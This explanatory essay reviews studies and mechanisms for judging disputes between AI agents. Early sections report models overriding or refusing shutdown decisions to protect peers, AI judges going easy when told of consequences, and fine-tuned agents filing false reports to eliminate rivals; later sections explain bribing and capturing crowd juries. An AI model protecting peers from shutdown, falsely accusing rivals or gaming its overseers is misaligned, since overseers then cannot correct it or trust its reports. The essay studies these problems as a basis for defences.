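Agents that appear loyal may not always be trying to protect anyone. *SurvAIval* (2026) compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who or what a decision would harm, and found that agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Not all models appear loyal, either. Of the four tested in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, some overrode shutdown decisions, some refused to make them and some complied.

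Potter and colleagues' scenarios also presented the reviewer with both a friendship and a shutdown, which may have encouraged it to act out a familiar story. The researchers list role-play as one possible cause, and Berkeley RDI's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), uses "peer-preservation" to describe behaviour without making a claim about intent. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the earlier evidence of models resisting their own shutdown to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, replied that the team's prompts contained no such language.

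### Hiding the consequences from the judge

Knowing the consequences of a verdict can affect it even when the judge has no history with the accused. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges whether 1,520 answers were safe, then asked about the same answers again with one added sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote the answers. The added sentence had the largest effect on verdicts about borderline answers, such as an accurate description of dangerous chemical reactions that left out the safety advice.

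On borderline answers from one test set, a warning that low scores would mean permanent shutdown lowered the share judged unsafe by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the judge. A promise that high scores would lead to release to millions of users lowered it by 4.0 to 9.8 points, although a judge worried about public safety should have become stricter. Sympathy for a model facing shutdown can't fully explain these results, since the larger drops came when shutdown wasn't mentioned.

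Gupta and colleagues compared every condition with the same baseline run, so an unusually strict baseline would make all the conditions look lenient, but the shift was similar in three judges. A search of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so an operator reading it would probably not have noticed their influence.

Dietrich proposes removing the names of the underlying models from everything a supervising model sees, but has not tested whether this helps. Hiding the names probably wouldn't stop a reviewer from protecting a peer, because the replication found the same protection for a human colleague, and a record of good cooperation strengthened it.

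A platform would probably do better not to tell the judge about its history with the accused agent or the penalty for a guilty verdict. The judge needs the rule, the log and the question, and another part of the system can decide afterwards whether to retrain the accused, suspend it or do nothing. Long-standing teammates already know their history, so the platform would have to send disputed cases to a judge that has never worked with the accused.

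## False accusations when agents can report each other

Teammates may approve each other's work without checking it, but competitors have a reason to make false accusations. If a platform removes agents that break its rules, an agent can win customers by accusing an innocent rival. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) measured how often agents make false reports and compared five ways for a platform to handle them.

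### Three simulated competitions

In each simulation, AI agents competed for up to 15 rounds under a list of rules and could report one another. Each report named an agent and gave a reason. If the platform removed an agent, that agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

In the social media simulation, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. Every round, 64 simulated users can each vote for one post, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. The rules are adapted from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims, among other things. In the chatbot simulation, two agents answer the same request, five simulated users each choose the answer they prefer, and the agent chosen by more users earns a point. The rules come from OpenAI's policies. In the fishery simulation, 4 to 20 agents take fish from one lake. The stock starts at 3,000 and regrows, but the fishery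 closes for everyone if the stock falls below 100. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

Half the agents in every run were "good" and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned the three simulations. The good agents in those runs had similar training on good advice and secure code.

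Other bad agents got aggressive instructions instead. One prompt told them to win at all costs but did not mention reporting. Another hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and a third told them outright to eliminate rivals by reporting them.

An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, separately decided which agents had broken a rule. A report counted as false if it accused an agent the judge had not flagged.

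### Why reports were more accurate in the fishery

On social media and in the chatbot contest, reports from the fine-tuned bad agents were false much more often than reports from the good ones. One bad agent reported a direct competitor and reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Nobody had trained it to misuse reports. Ye and Steinhardt connect this to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased the number of false reports on social media. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in these two simulations.

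In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offenders. On social media, however, removing any rival frees up votes, whether or not the rival followed the rules.

Offenders may also have been easier to spot in the fishery, where agents see each other's catches. But chatbot agents see their last opponent's full answer, and real offenders were about as common in both settings. In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt checked, GPT-5-mini flagged 56% of chatbot agents and 55% of fishery agents. Even in the fishery, agents with aggressive prompts filed many false reports, so the setting alone did not keep reports accurate.

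The bad agents probably didn't calculate carefully how much they would gain by removing another agent. If 16 equally popular agents share the votes, removing one raises each survivor's reward by 6.7%. With 64 agents, the gain is only 1.6%. Yet the rate of false reports was about the same in large groups as in small ones.

### Removing everyone who is reported

The simplest mechanism, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. An agent can report each of its rivals once per round, so a single bad agent could get all its rivals removed in one round.

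When the bad agents were fine-tuned, Naive removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones on social media and in the chatbot contest. It worked better in the fishery, where the reports were mostly accurate. But when the bad agents were instead prompted to win at all costs, false reports got most of the fishing agents removed within three rounds.

### Checking reports and punishing accusers

In the Checked mechanism, a small AI model, Qwen3-0.6B, verifies each report. The verifier reads the rules, the accuser's reason and the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds. The platform removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation.

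Checked stops many false reports from succeeding, but every report requires a check and a false accuser faces no penalty. It can accuse the same rival again in the next round, when the verifier might make a mistake. If the verifier has an independent 5% chance of convicting an innocent agent each time, an innocent agent accused in all 15 rounds has a 54% chance of being removed.

Backfire adds a rule that the platform removes the accuser if the verifier rejects its report. In the example with 16 equally popular agents, a successful false report raises the accuser's reward by 6.7%, while a rejected one eliminates all its future reward. A false report therefore increases the accuser's expected reward only if the verifier would accept it more than 94% of the time.

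The same calculation discourages true reports. A selfish agent that has seen a real violation should keep quiet unless the verifier confirms more than 94% of true reports. The good agents had instructions to report violations, so they took the risk, and Backfire removed some of them after honest mistakes or verifier errors. If the verifier confirms 80% of true reports, an agent that files five true reports has a 33% chance of staying on the platform.

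Stone's protocol for disputes between clients and agents has a milder penalty, since a frivolous accuser loses only the filing fee. But any penalty for rejected reports can still punish honest accusers, because a verifier may reject a true report when the evidence is weak. A platform could penalize only the reports that the record contradicts, and simply dismiss those it can't confirm.

### Giving each accuser a reputation

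RepVote tracks how reliable each accuser has been. It calculates:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier upheld, and f is the number it rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, so a new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one.

Each report adds the accuser's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. When the score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the accused. The reputation of every agent that contributed to the score then changes, and the score returns to zero. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but a report from an agent with a reputation of 0.50 triggers one only if earlier reports have raised the score.

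In RepVote, an accuser's reputation affects only whether the verifier checks the case. A low reputation never gets the accuser removed, so RepVote avoids Backfire's most severe mistake. But a dishonest agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. If a quarter of its reports are false, its reputation settles at 0.75, which is high enough for it to keep triggering checks on its own.

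Ye and Steinhardt considered counting each rejected report three times. This penalizes false reports more heavily, but an agent whose reports are half false still settles at 0.25 and falls no further. EscRepVote therefore increases the penalty with each rejection, counting the first rejected report three times, the second six times and the third nine times.

The table shows an agent's reputation after one upheld report and two rejected ones. The last column shows how many of 300 reports the verifier could reject while the agent kept a reputation of at least 2/3.

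| Rule | Reputation | After one upheld and two rejected | Rejections possible in 300 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | (2 + v) / (3 + v + f) | 3/6 = 0.50 | 100 |
| Threefold penalty | (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f) | 3/10 = 0.30 | 42 |
| EscRepVote | (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)) | 3/13 ≈ 0.23 | 9 |

Ye and Steinhardt prove that the number of rejections possible with N reports grows roughly as N/3 under RepVote, N/7 under the threefold penalty and √(N/3) under EscRepVote. If any fixed share of an agent's reports is false, its reputation under EscRepVote eventually falls towards zero.

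The proof also applies to honest agents, because the formula counts every rejected report, whether or not it was false. Suppose an honest agent files 50 true reports and the verifier confirms 40. Its reputation is 0.79 under RepVote but only 0.20 under EscRepVote. On a long-running platform, EscRepVote could eventually ignore the honest agents that report most often. Letting old rejections expire might help, though it would also restore the influence of dishonest agents. If the verifier instead confirms a false report, the accuser's reputation rises.

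### Results in 12 settings

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms in all 12 combinations of the three simulations and four kinds of bad agent. They scored each mechanism by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of innocent agents it removed as the run proceeded. Removing agents at random scores 1. A mechanism that consistently removed three times as large a share of violators as of innocent agents would score 3.

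| Mechanism | Settings in first place | Settings in first or second | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Naive did worse than random removal in 5 of the 12 settings. Backfire had the most first places, all in settings where the prompts hinted at or ordered false reports. Agents with those prompts accused so many rivals that Backfire identified and removed them. But Backfire also had the worst result in the comparison, 0.72, in the chatbot contest with fine-tuned bad agents. Choosing Backfire for its best results would be a large risk, because operators rarely know what kind of bad agent they will face.

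EscRepVote was the most dependable method, finishing first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third in the other, 0.01 behind RepVote. It also used less computation for verification than Checked in 8 settings, because it ignored many reports from unreliable agents.

Small differences between scores may be noise, because each average comes from only eight runs. In a separate test of penalty sizes, four runs of EscRepVote with the same threefold penalty scored 3.40 on social media with fine-tuned agents, compared with 2.76 in the main comparison.

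A high score also doesn't mean that a mechanism removed many violators. One that steadily removed 10% of violators and 2% of innocent agents would score 5, while one that removed 90% of violators and 30% of innocent agents would score 3. A platform where violations are very harmful might prefer the second mechanism despite its lower score.

### Mistakes in the ground truth

The ground truth in this study is the opinion of an AI judge, GPT-5-mini. Ye and Steinhardt compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive system that uses GPT-5.4 and detailed criteria. The two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the simulation. OpenAI made both models, so they may share mistakes that this comparison cannot reveal.

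When GPT-5-mini and the stronger judge disagreed, GPT-5-mini was usually more lenient. In the fishery, the stronger judge found violations by 81 of the 218 agents that GPT-5-mini cleared. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that their violation rates are conservative. The same leniency may make their counts of false reports too high, because some of the cleared agents could have been guilty. The agents' written reasoning is also evidence that bad agents misused reports. In the social media setting, bad agents' reasoning linked reports to removing rivals far more often than good agents' reasoning did.

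Early removal can also lead to a bad agent being labeled innocent. An agent is labeled a violator only if it breaks a rule during the run, and the platform may remove a bad agent before it does.

The simulated agents were also either good or bad. Real agents might report honestly for months and make a false accusation only when a large contract was at stake. Under EscRepVote, an agent with 18 upheld reports would have enough reputation to make three false accusations that each triggered a check without anyone else's support.

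Nobody attacked the verifier either. Its prompt includes the accuser's stated reason, so a dishonest agent can use that reason to influence it. Other AI judges have accepted agents' false claims of progress, and the verifier is a very small model, so a carefully written accusation could probably mislead it.

### Retaliation against accusers

An agent that reports a violation may also become a target. Ye and Steinhardt's agents never learned who had reported them, which made revenge difficult. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied a simulated town where ten agents could steal, punch, intimidate and burn buildings. In the experiment that let agents report crimes from anywhere, 32 of the 272 crimes were against agents that had reported a crime.

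Some of those attacks may have been unrelated to the reports. One agent, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict through physical confrontations, committed 86% of all the crimes and might have attacked the same victims without any reports. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found little sign of retaliation in small models that could pay to punish one another. The punishment an agent received had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next round.

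Evidence that people retaliate is stronger. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and each rating appeared immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a problematic rating, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

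Fear of this response seems to have discouraged complaints. Only 1.4% of buyers' ratings in a sample from eBay's US site were problematic, yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions.

One remedy is to hide ratings until both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. When the programming marketplace RentACoder adopted this system in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The clearest effect was that people copied each other's ratings less. Average ratings did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that people complained more.

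An agent platform could similarly hide the accuser's name from the accused. The judges may still need to know whether the accuser is a competitor, since Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a report against a direct rival may need to be weighted differently. Hiding the name can't help in a dispute with a client, because the agent already knows who complained.

Punishing agents for retaliation or false reports may do little to deter them. In the simulated town, punished agents typically committed another crime within one game hour. Nearly all the punishments went to the same conflict-seeking agent, so the result may not hold for others. Still, it is a reason to prefer EscRepVote's approach, which limits the harm from a dishonest agent's reports even if the agent never changes its behaviour.

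### Coordinated accusers

People also organise in groups to file false or unfair reports. In *Reporting for Duty*, Grossman, Ewald and colleagues (2020) investigated a network in Pakistan that reported Facebook and Instagram accounts it considered hostile to Islam or the Pakistani government. Organisers posted direct links to the reporting forms, and some groups required each member to have at least two fake accounts. A browser extension filed the reports automatically, pausing for a minute after every ten.

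The network claimed more than 200 successes, but Grossman and colleagues could not confirm that its reports had caused the suspensions. Some of the accounts had clearly broken Facebook's rules. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) mentions a similar campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where fans of celebrities publicly coordinated reports against critics.

Convicting an agent once enough others have accused it would be a mistake, because a group can agree to accuse an innocent agent. *A Collusion-Resistant Automation Scheme for Social Moderation Systems* describes this problem among human users and proposes looking at the relations between accusers and accused to identify such groups. That might work for agents too, for example if several accounts with the same owner always report the same rivals.

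EscRepVote is particularly vulnerable to new accounts because each starts with enough reputation to trigger a check. A dishonest owner could replace every discredited agent with a new one. Giving new agents less influence would limit this, but the platform would also ignore more of the first reports that are honest. Charging a deposit for each account might be better, since an honest owner would get it back.

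Most human users seem to report honestly when they have little to gain from lying. False reports carried no penalty on Yahoo! Answers, a question-and-answer site, but *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that users who filed more reports also had more upheld by human inspectors, and concluded that most reports were valid. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because it would be just as high if exactly half of each user's reports were false.

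Yahoo Answers tried something similar to RepVote years before AI agents existed. Small Business SEM's *Yahoo Answers Expands Community Moderation* reports that the site measured its trust in both the accuser and the accused to decide how to handle a report. Trusted reporters did not know they had this status, which would have made it harder to build up trust deliberately and then exploit it.

### When the platform itself is dishonest

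All these safeguards depend on an honest platform operator. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a dishonest one by dividing the town's agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform. A script made that organisation file 55 false reports against the other organisations' agents. The organisation was also the only judge and kept the only log. It upheld all 55 reports, rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed, and deleted its own agents' crimes from the log.

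In another version, every organisation kept its own copy of a log in which each action carried a digital signature. A report was proven only if every organisation except the accused agent's found the signed entry for the crime. None of the 55 false reports succeeded, because the honest organisation that checked each one found no such entry.

The researchers designed the signed-log system themselves, and its rules made this result almost inevitable. They also found that 92% of reports led to proof with the log, compared with 42% with witnesses. That gap comes mostly from an assumption, because they used Australian crime statistics to set the chance of proof from witnesses.

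The experiment still identifies a sensible precaution: an organisation that competes with the accused should not control the only copy of the record.

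## Courts that pay jurors for voting with the majority

Online courts such as Kleros pay jurors for agreeing with one another, because the court has no known correct verdict to check their votes against. A platform can keep competitors from judging each other by hiring strangers as jurors, but strangers have little reason to read a long log carefully. A flat fee wouldn't give them one, because jurors who guess would earn it too.

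### How a case goes through Kleros

Lesaege, Ast and George (2019) describe the procedure in *Kleros*. Kleros runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that can hold money and run programs. The two sides of a deal put the payment under the control of such a program and name Kleros as arbitrator. They also choose a specialised court, the number of jurors and the possible verdicts, such as "reimburse the client" or "pay the contractor".

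Anyone can volunteer as a juror by depositing tokens called PNK in a court. When a dispute arrives, the software draws tokens at random, and each token drawn gives its owner one vote. In one example, six people have deposited a total of 10,000 tokens and the case needs five votes. Two of the tokens drawn belong to the same person, who therefore casts two votes.

The jurors examine the evidence separately and vote in two steps. Each juror first submits a scrambled code that commits them to a vote without revealing it. Once all the codes are in, the jurors reveal their votes and the software checks each vote against its code. This prevents jurors from copying one another's votes or changing their own after seeing how the others voted.

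Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee. The others forfeit their fee and part of their deposit, and the majority shares both. Suppose three jurors can each earn a $10 fee or lose $20 of their deposit. If they all agree, each earns $10. If they split 2–1, the outvoted juror loses $20 and the other two earn $25 each.

The losing party can appeal to a panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a case can go from 3 jurors to 7, 15, 31 and 63. At $10 per juror, the fourth appeal would cost $630 in fees, more than the $500 website job that WIPO uses as its example. The final ruling determines which jurors are paid at every level, so a juror who voted in a 3–0 majority loses money if an appeal reverses the verdict.

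### Why jurors might vote for the truth

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. People expect other people to think of the booth, though many other places would work as well. Such an answer is called a *Schelling point*.

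Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed in 2014 that the truth could serve as a Schelling point for voters. Lesaege and colleagues give the example of asking many strangers whether it rained in Paris this morning and paying those who match the majority. Each voter expects the others to check the weather and report it, so each does best by doing the same.

Paying jurors for matching the majority would also support a court that always convicts, because jurors who expect the others to convict earn more by convicting too. Jurors will settle on the truth only if it is the most obvious answer to coordinate on. That is likely when the question is whether it rained in Paris, but jurors reading an agent's log may instead go by the agent's confident closing message, the size of the client's loss, or the verdict in the last similar case.

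Lesaege and colleagues accept that a subjective dispute may have no perfect Schelling point. They reply that some answers will still seem more likely than others, and that honest jurors can afford to lose occasionally if they usually win. Both points may be true, but the answer that jurors think is most likely to win isn't necessarily the right one.

### Paid to predict the other jurors

Suppose a client accuses an agent of inventing a test result. One of three jurors reads the whole log and finds the genuine test run, so this juror knows that the agent is innocent. But the entry is easy to miss, and the juror thinks each of the others has an 80% chance of missing it and voting to convict. With the fees and deposits above, the juror faces these payoffs:

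| | Others both convict (64%) | Others split (32%) | Others both acquit (4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to acquit | −$20 | +$25 | +$10 | −$4.40 |
| Vote to convict | +$10 | +$25 | −$20 | +$13.60 |

The juror earns $18 more on average by convicting an agent they know is innocent. The agent's owner can make a conviction less likely by pointing out the log entry in the evidence, so that every juror sees it and expects the others to see it too.

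Appeals can also help, because acquitting becomes the better choice if the juror expects the owner to appeal and a larger panel to find the test run. However, Lesaege and colleagues expect most parties to appeal rarely or not at all, because the fees rise quickly. In small cases, the juror mostly has to guess how two other people will vote.

The reward for careful reading can also be small. Suppose 80% of a court's final verdicts favour the client. A juror who always votes for the client without opening the log earns $4 per case on average, leaving aside any share of other jurors' losses. A careful juror who matches the final verdict 90% of the time earns $7, and few people would spend an hour reading a log for the extra $3.

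### A bribe that may cost nothing

Paying jurors for voting with the majority also makes an unusual bribe possible. Buterin (2015) describes it in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. P is what a juror earns for voting with the majority, and epsilon (ε) is a small extra amount. In the simplest version, jurors in the minority earn nothing but lose no deposit.

Suppose the agent is innocent and the client wants a conviction anyway. The client promises to pay P + ε to every juror who votes to convict, but only if the majority acquits. Each juror then faces these payoffs:

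| | Others acquit | Others convict |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to acquit | P | 0 |
| Vote to convict, without the promise | 0 | P |
| Vote to convict, with the promise | P + ε | P |

The promised bribe makes voting to convict pay more whatever the other jurors do, which economists call a dominant strategy. If every juror follows it, the majority convicts, so the condition for paying the bribe is not met and the client pays nothing.

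Jurors don't have to believe the bribe will work. Even a juror who is certain the others will acquit earns more by convicting, because the client bears the risk of failure. The promise must be credible, but the client could ensure this by locking the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically.

If outvoted jurors also lose a deposit D, the promise has to cover that as well:

promised payment > P + D

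With a $10 fee and $20 at risk, a promise of just over $30 to each juror who votes to convict is enough on a panel of three. The client pays only if those jurors are in the minority, which on that panel means one juror at most, so a client could try to recover $500 while risking about $31. On larger panels in Kleros, the promise must be higher because the majority shares what the minority loses.

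Keeping votes secret until the end doesn't prevent this. It stops jurors from copying each other, but they reveal their votes afterwards, and the client can use those votes to decide whom to pay.

### Defences against the bribe

Appeals make the bribe riskier for the client. The final ruling decides who gets paid, so the client has to promise compensation to bribed jurors on every earlier panel too. The table shows the most the client might have to pay if the last panel narrowly acquits, assuming a promise of $31 per juror at every level.

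| Appeals | Panels | Jurors the client might have to pay | Money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | $31 |
| One | 3, 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | $186 |
| Two | 3, 7, 15 | 3 + 7 + 7 = 17 | $527 |
| Three | 3, 7, 15, 31 | 3 + 7 + 15 + 15 = 40 | $1,240 |

After two appeals, the client has to risk more than the $500 job is worth. But if jurors keep accepting the client's offer, the client still pays no bribes, while the agent's owner pays for the appeals. Three failed appeals would cost the owner $530 in jurors' fees, so an innocent owner could easily give up before the client does.

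Buterin discusses a similar defence, in which each round of voting decides who earned the rewards in the round before. In theory, an attacker would have to corrupt every future round. In practice, an attacker willing to pay everyone in one distant round could make jurors expect that round to be corrupt. Jurors in the round before it would then have a reason to cooperate with the attacker, and so would jurors in each earlier round, back to the present.

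Larger deposits are a simpler defense against bribery. Buterin describes a scheme by Paul Sztorc in which the closer the vote, the more of their deposit minority voters lose, up to all of it. The attack still works, but the briber needs much more money. However, an honest juror who is narrowly outvoted also loses the most, and narrow votes are probably most common in hard cases, so careful people might stop volunteering for those.

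Jurors could also try to cheat the briber by splitting their votes. If 51% voted for the truth and 49% took the bribe, the right verdict would win and the briber would have to pay nearly half the panel. Lesaege and colleagues cite this kind of mixed strategy as an answer to the attack and give Buterin's post as the source. But Buterin explains in the same post that the strategy fails because any single juror does better by always taking the bribe.

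*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that rival bribes may make even the basic system somewhat resistant to bribery. For example, the agent's owner could promise P + ε to jurors who vote to acquit if the majority convicts. Convicting is then no longer dominant, because each juror earns slightly more by being in the minority, whichever side that is. The owner's offer removes the client's advantage but gives jurors no reason to vote truthfully, and the owner needs as much money as the client.

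Lesaege and colleagues also rely on the value of Kleros's token, PNK, to deter bribery. If people learned that bribes decided cases, they would stop using the court and PNK would lose value, which would hurt every juror who holds it. That should discourage jurors from selling their votes in a famous case. It is a weaker deterrent in an obscure $500 dispute, where nobody may notice the bribe. A juror with 0.1% of the tokens would also bear only 0.1% of the loss while keeping the whole bribe.

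People may refuse bribes. Buterin points out that the same attack should work in theory against the miners who maintain Bitcoin, yet Bitcoin has survived, perhaps because enough miners act honestly. Kleros studied how users responded to a P + epsilon attack in a pilot called Doges on Trial, but its short paper gives no figures from the test. We can't safely assume either that every juror would take such a bribe or that enough would refuse.

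### Buying votes and hiding who owns them

Someone with enough money can acquire their own votes instead of bribing other jurors. This would be cheap in a court that drew accounts at random, because an attacker facing 100 honest jurors could open 200 accounts and expect to win two thirds of the seats. Kleros prevents this by drawing tokens instead of accounts, so a person with 3,000 tokens has the same expected number of votes whether the tokens are in one account or thirty.

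But drawing tokens to select jurors gives more votes to people who hold more tokens. Lesaege and colleagues say that an attacker would need half of all tokens to control the court, and that buying that many would drive up the price. Appeals work well against a smaller holder if everyone else votes correctly. In that case, a holder with 30% of the tokens would get a majority on 22% of three-juror panels, 13% of seven-juror panels and 5% of fifteen-juror panels.

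But honest jurors make mistakes, and an attacker benefits from all of them. If the attacker holds a share s of the tokens and honest jurors are right with probability p, the chance that any one vote is wrong is:

s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

This exceeds one half when s is greater than 1 − 1/(2p). If honest jurors are right 70% of the time and err independently, an attacker needs 29% of the tokens to make wrong verdicts more likely than right ones. Every appeal to a larger panel then helps the attacker. Stake concentration is more dangerous in harder cases, because the threshold falls from 44% if honest jurors are right 90% of the time to 17% if they are right 60% of the time.

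Splitting tokens between accounts doesn't win extra votes, but it can hide that one person controls several accounts. A panel of seven accounts might belong to three people, so a reader could mistake their 6–1 verdict for the opinion of seven jurors.

In some systems, a person could also vote each way from a separate account and then reveal only the vote that seems likely to win. Kleros discourages this by penalizing an unrevealed vote at least as heavily as a losing one.

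### The market on Ukraine's minerals

The best-known failure of a court like this concerned a bet on Polymarket, where people trade shares in predictions and a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens. When traders dispute an outcome, holders of a token called UMA decide it. They judge events rather than AI agents, but deciding whether an event met a written condition is much like deciding whether an agent met the terms of a job.

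On UMA, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5%. The rest become final after a wait of two hours to two days. Disputed proposals can go to a vote, which takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters on the losing side lose tokens. UMA doesn't draw voters at random, so large token holders can vote in every case. It also has no appeal to a larger panel.

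In March 2025, traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, in a market with a trading volume of about $7 million. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the implied probability of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not reached an official agreement. Someone had proposed "Yes", someone else challenged it, and the token holders then voted for it.

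Polymarket acknowledged that the verdict had resolved the market too soon and contradicted the company's own clarification of the rules. But it refused to refund anyone, because it did not consider this a "market failure".

Many people blamed one large token holder. The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* repeats the allegation that a single actor controlled about 25% of the voting power. A CoinDesk report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, named the wallet BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and had voted "Yes".

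The wallet's owner could have held a quarter of the votes, though the figures don't prove it, because the 1.3 million tokens may have been only part of that person's holdings. According to the Polymarket Guide's *Community Reaction*, a community page and so a weak source, BornTooLate had three wallets with about 2 million tokens each at the time of a later dispute.

Even a holder with 25% of the votes could not have decided the case alone. If "Yes" needed 65% of the votes, the threshold that later research reports for UMA, the holder needed another 40 percentage points, or 53% of everyone else's votes.

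*Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* gives another explanation, also unproven, from a trader known as Tenadome, who denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. Tenadome claimed that the usual large holders, who didn't bet on Polymarket, had ignored the clarification to collect their rewards and avoid penalties. If so, the voters reached a wrong verdict without a bribe or a plot, because each expected the others to vote "Yes".

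The profits are also inconclusive. CoinDesk found that the largest winner made just over $55,000, and estimated that 1.3 million tokens would have cost more than $2 million. That price is weak evidence against an attack, because the owner had been collecting tokens for over a year and still had them afterwards. A trader who bought "Yes" at 9 cents would have needed to bet only about $5,400 to make $55,000.

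### Who votes on UMA disputes

Later analyses found that a few wallets dominate UMA's votes. *SoK* (2025), a review of prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any outcome. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports a Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets cast about half the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. One person can hold several wallets, so the number of people could be smaller.

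Many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, summarised in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), found that at least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Biased votes may have decided fewer disputes than that, since the voter's holding could have been tiny or the verdict obvious.

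One prominent voter, who lost membership of a UMA group over allegations of manipulation, admitted to voting on markets while holding bets in them. The voter defended this by saying the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". This is partly true, since people who bet on an event tend to follow it closely. Kleros has a similar problem if the people who best understand coding agents also sell them.

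A secret vote doesn't keep these voters independent. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes them arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom. *SoK* adds that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders openly back the wrong outcome early. It recommends secret ballots, random panels and larger panels on appeal, all of which Kleros has.

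In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an attack on a UMA vote could be profitable. They compared the money that depended on the outcome of each of 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. In 24 markets, or 0.8%, the money at stake exceeded the value of the tokens.

The other markets weren't necessarily safe. UMA penalises only voters who lose, so an attacker who wins the vote keeps all the tokens. The main deterrent is that the tokens might lose value, but Liu and colleagues object that this loss has no fixed relation to what the attacker gains from a particular market. *SoK* warns that a fall in the token's price would also make the next attack cheaper.

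Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review, in which anyone could post a bond to challenge a vote before a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the deposits of those who voted for a wrong outcome and use them to compensate the victims. Each vote would need enough deposits behind it to make cheating unprofitable. In simulations, rewards of about $480 or less per case attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that the system could secure, even when checking the evidence was expensive.

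This would change what jurors are paid to predict. A juror who expects an honest and careful reviewer has a reason to vote for the truth even when the other jurors won't. But the system then depends on the reviewer. Liu and colleagues also apply it only to questions with a clear right answer.

### How often these verdicts are right

Lesaege and colleagues write that the idea behind Kleros has largely worked as expected in experiments and early applications. Their paper does not compare Kleros's verdicts with those of courts or experts, or report rates of appeal, reversal or juror participation. The paper's story of three jurors drawn from almost 3,000 candidates is an illustration.

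Reversal rates on appeal would be hard to interpret. If jurors were right 70% of the time and erred independently, and every case were appealed from a panel of three to a panel of seven, the larger panel would reverse 29% of verdicts. About two thirds of those reversals would correct a mistake, and the rest would introduce one.

UMA has published enough data for outsiders to study, but much of it is of little use for judging accuracy. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that the first proposed outcome matched the final one in more than 99.7% of a large set of Polymarket markets from September to November 2025. An unchallenged proposal becomes final automatically, so the high match rate is mainly evidence that most outcomes are obvious. It doesn't measure how often voters are right when someone objects.

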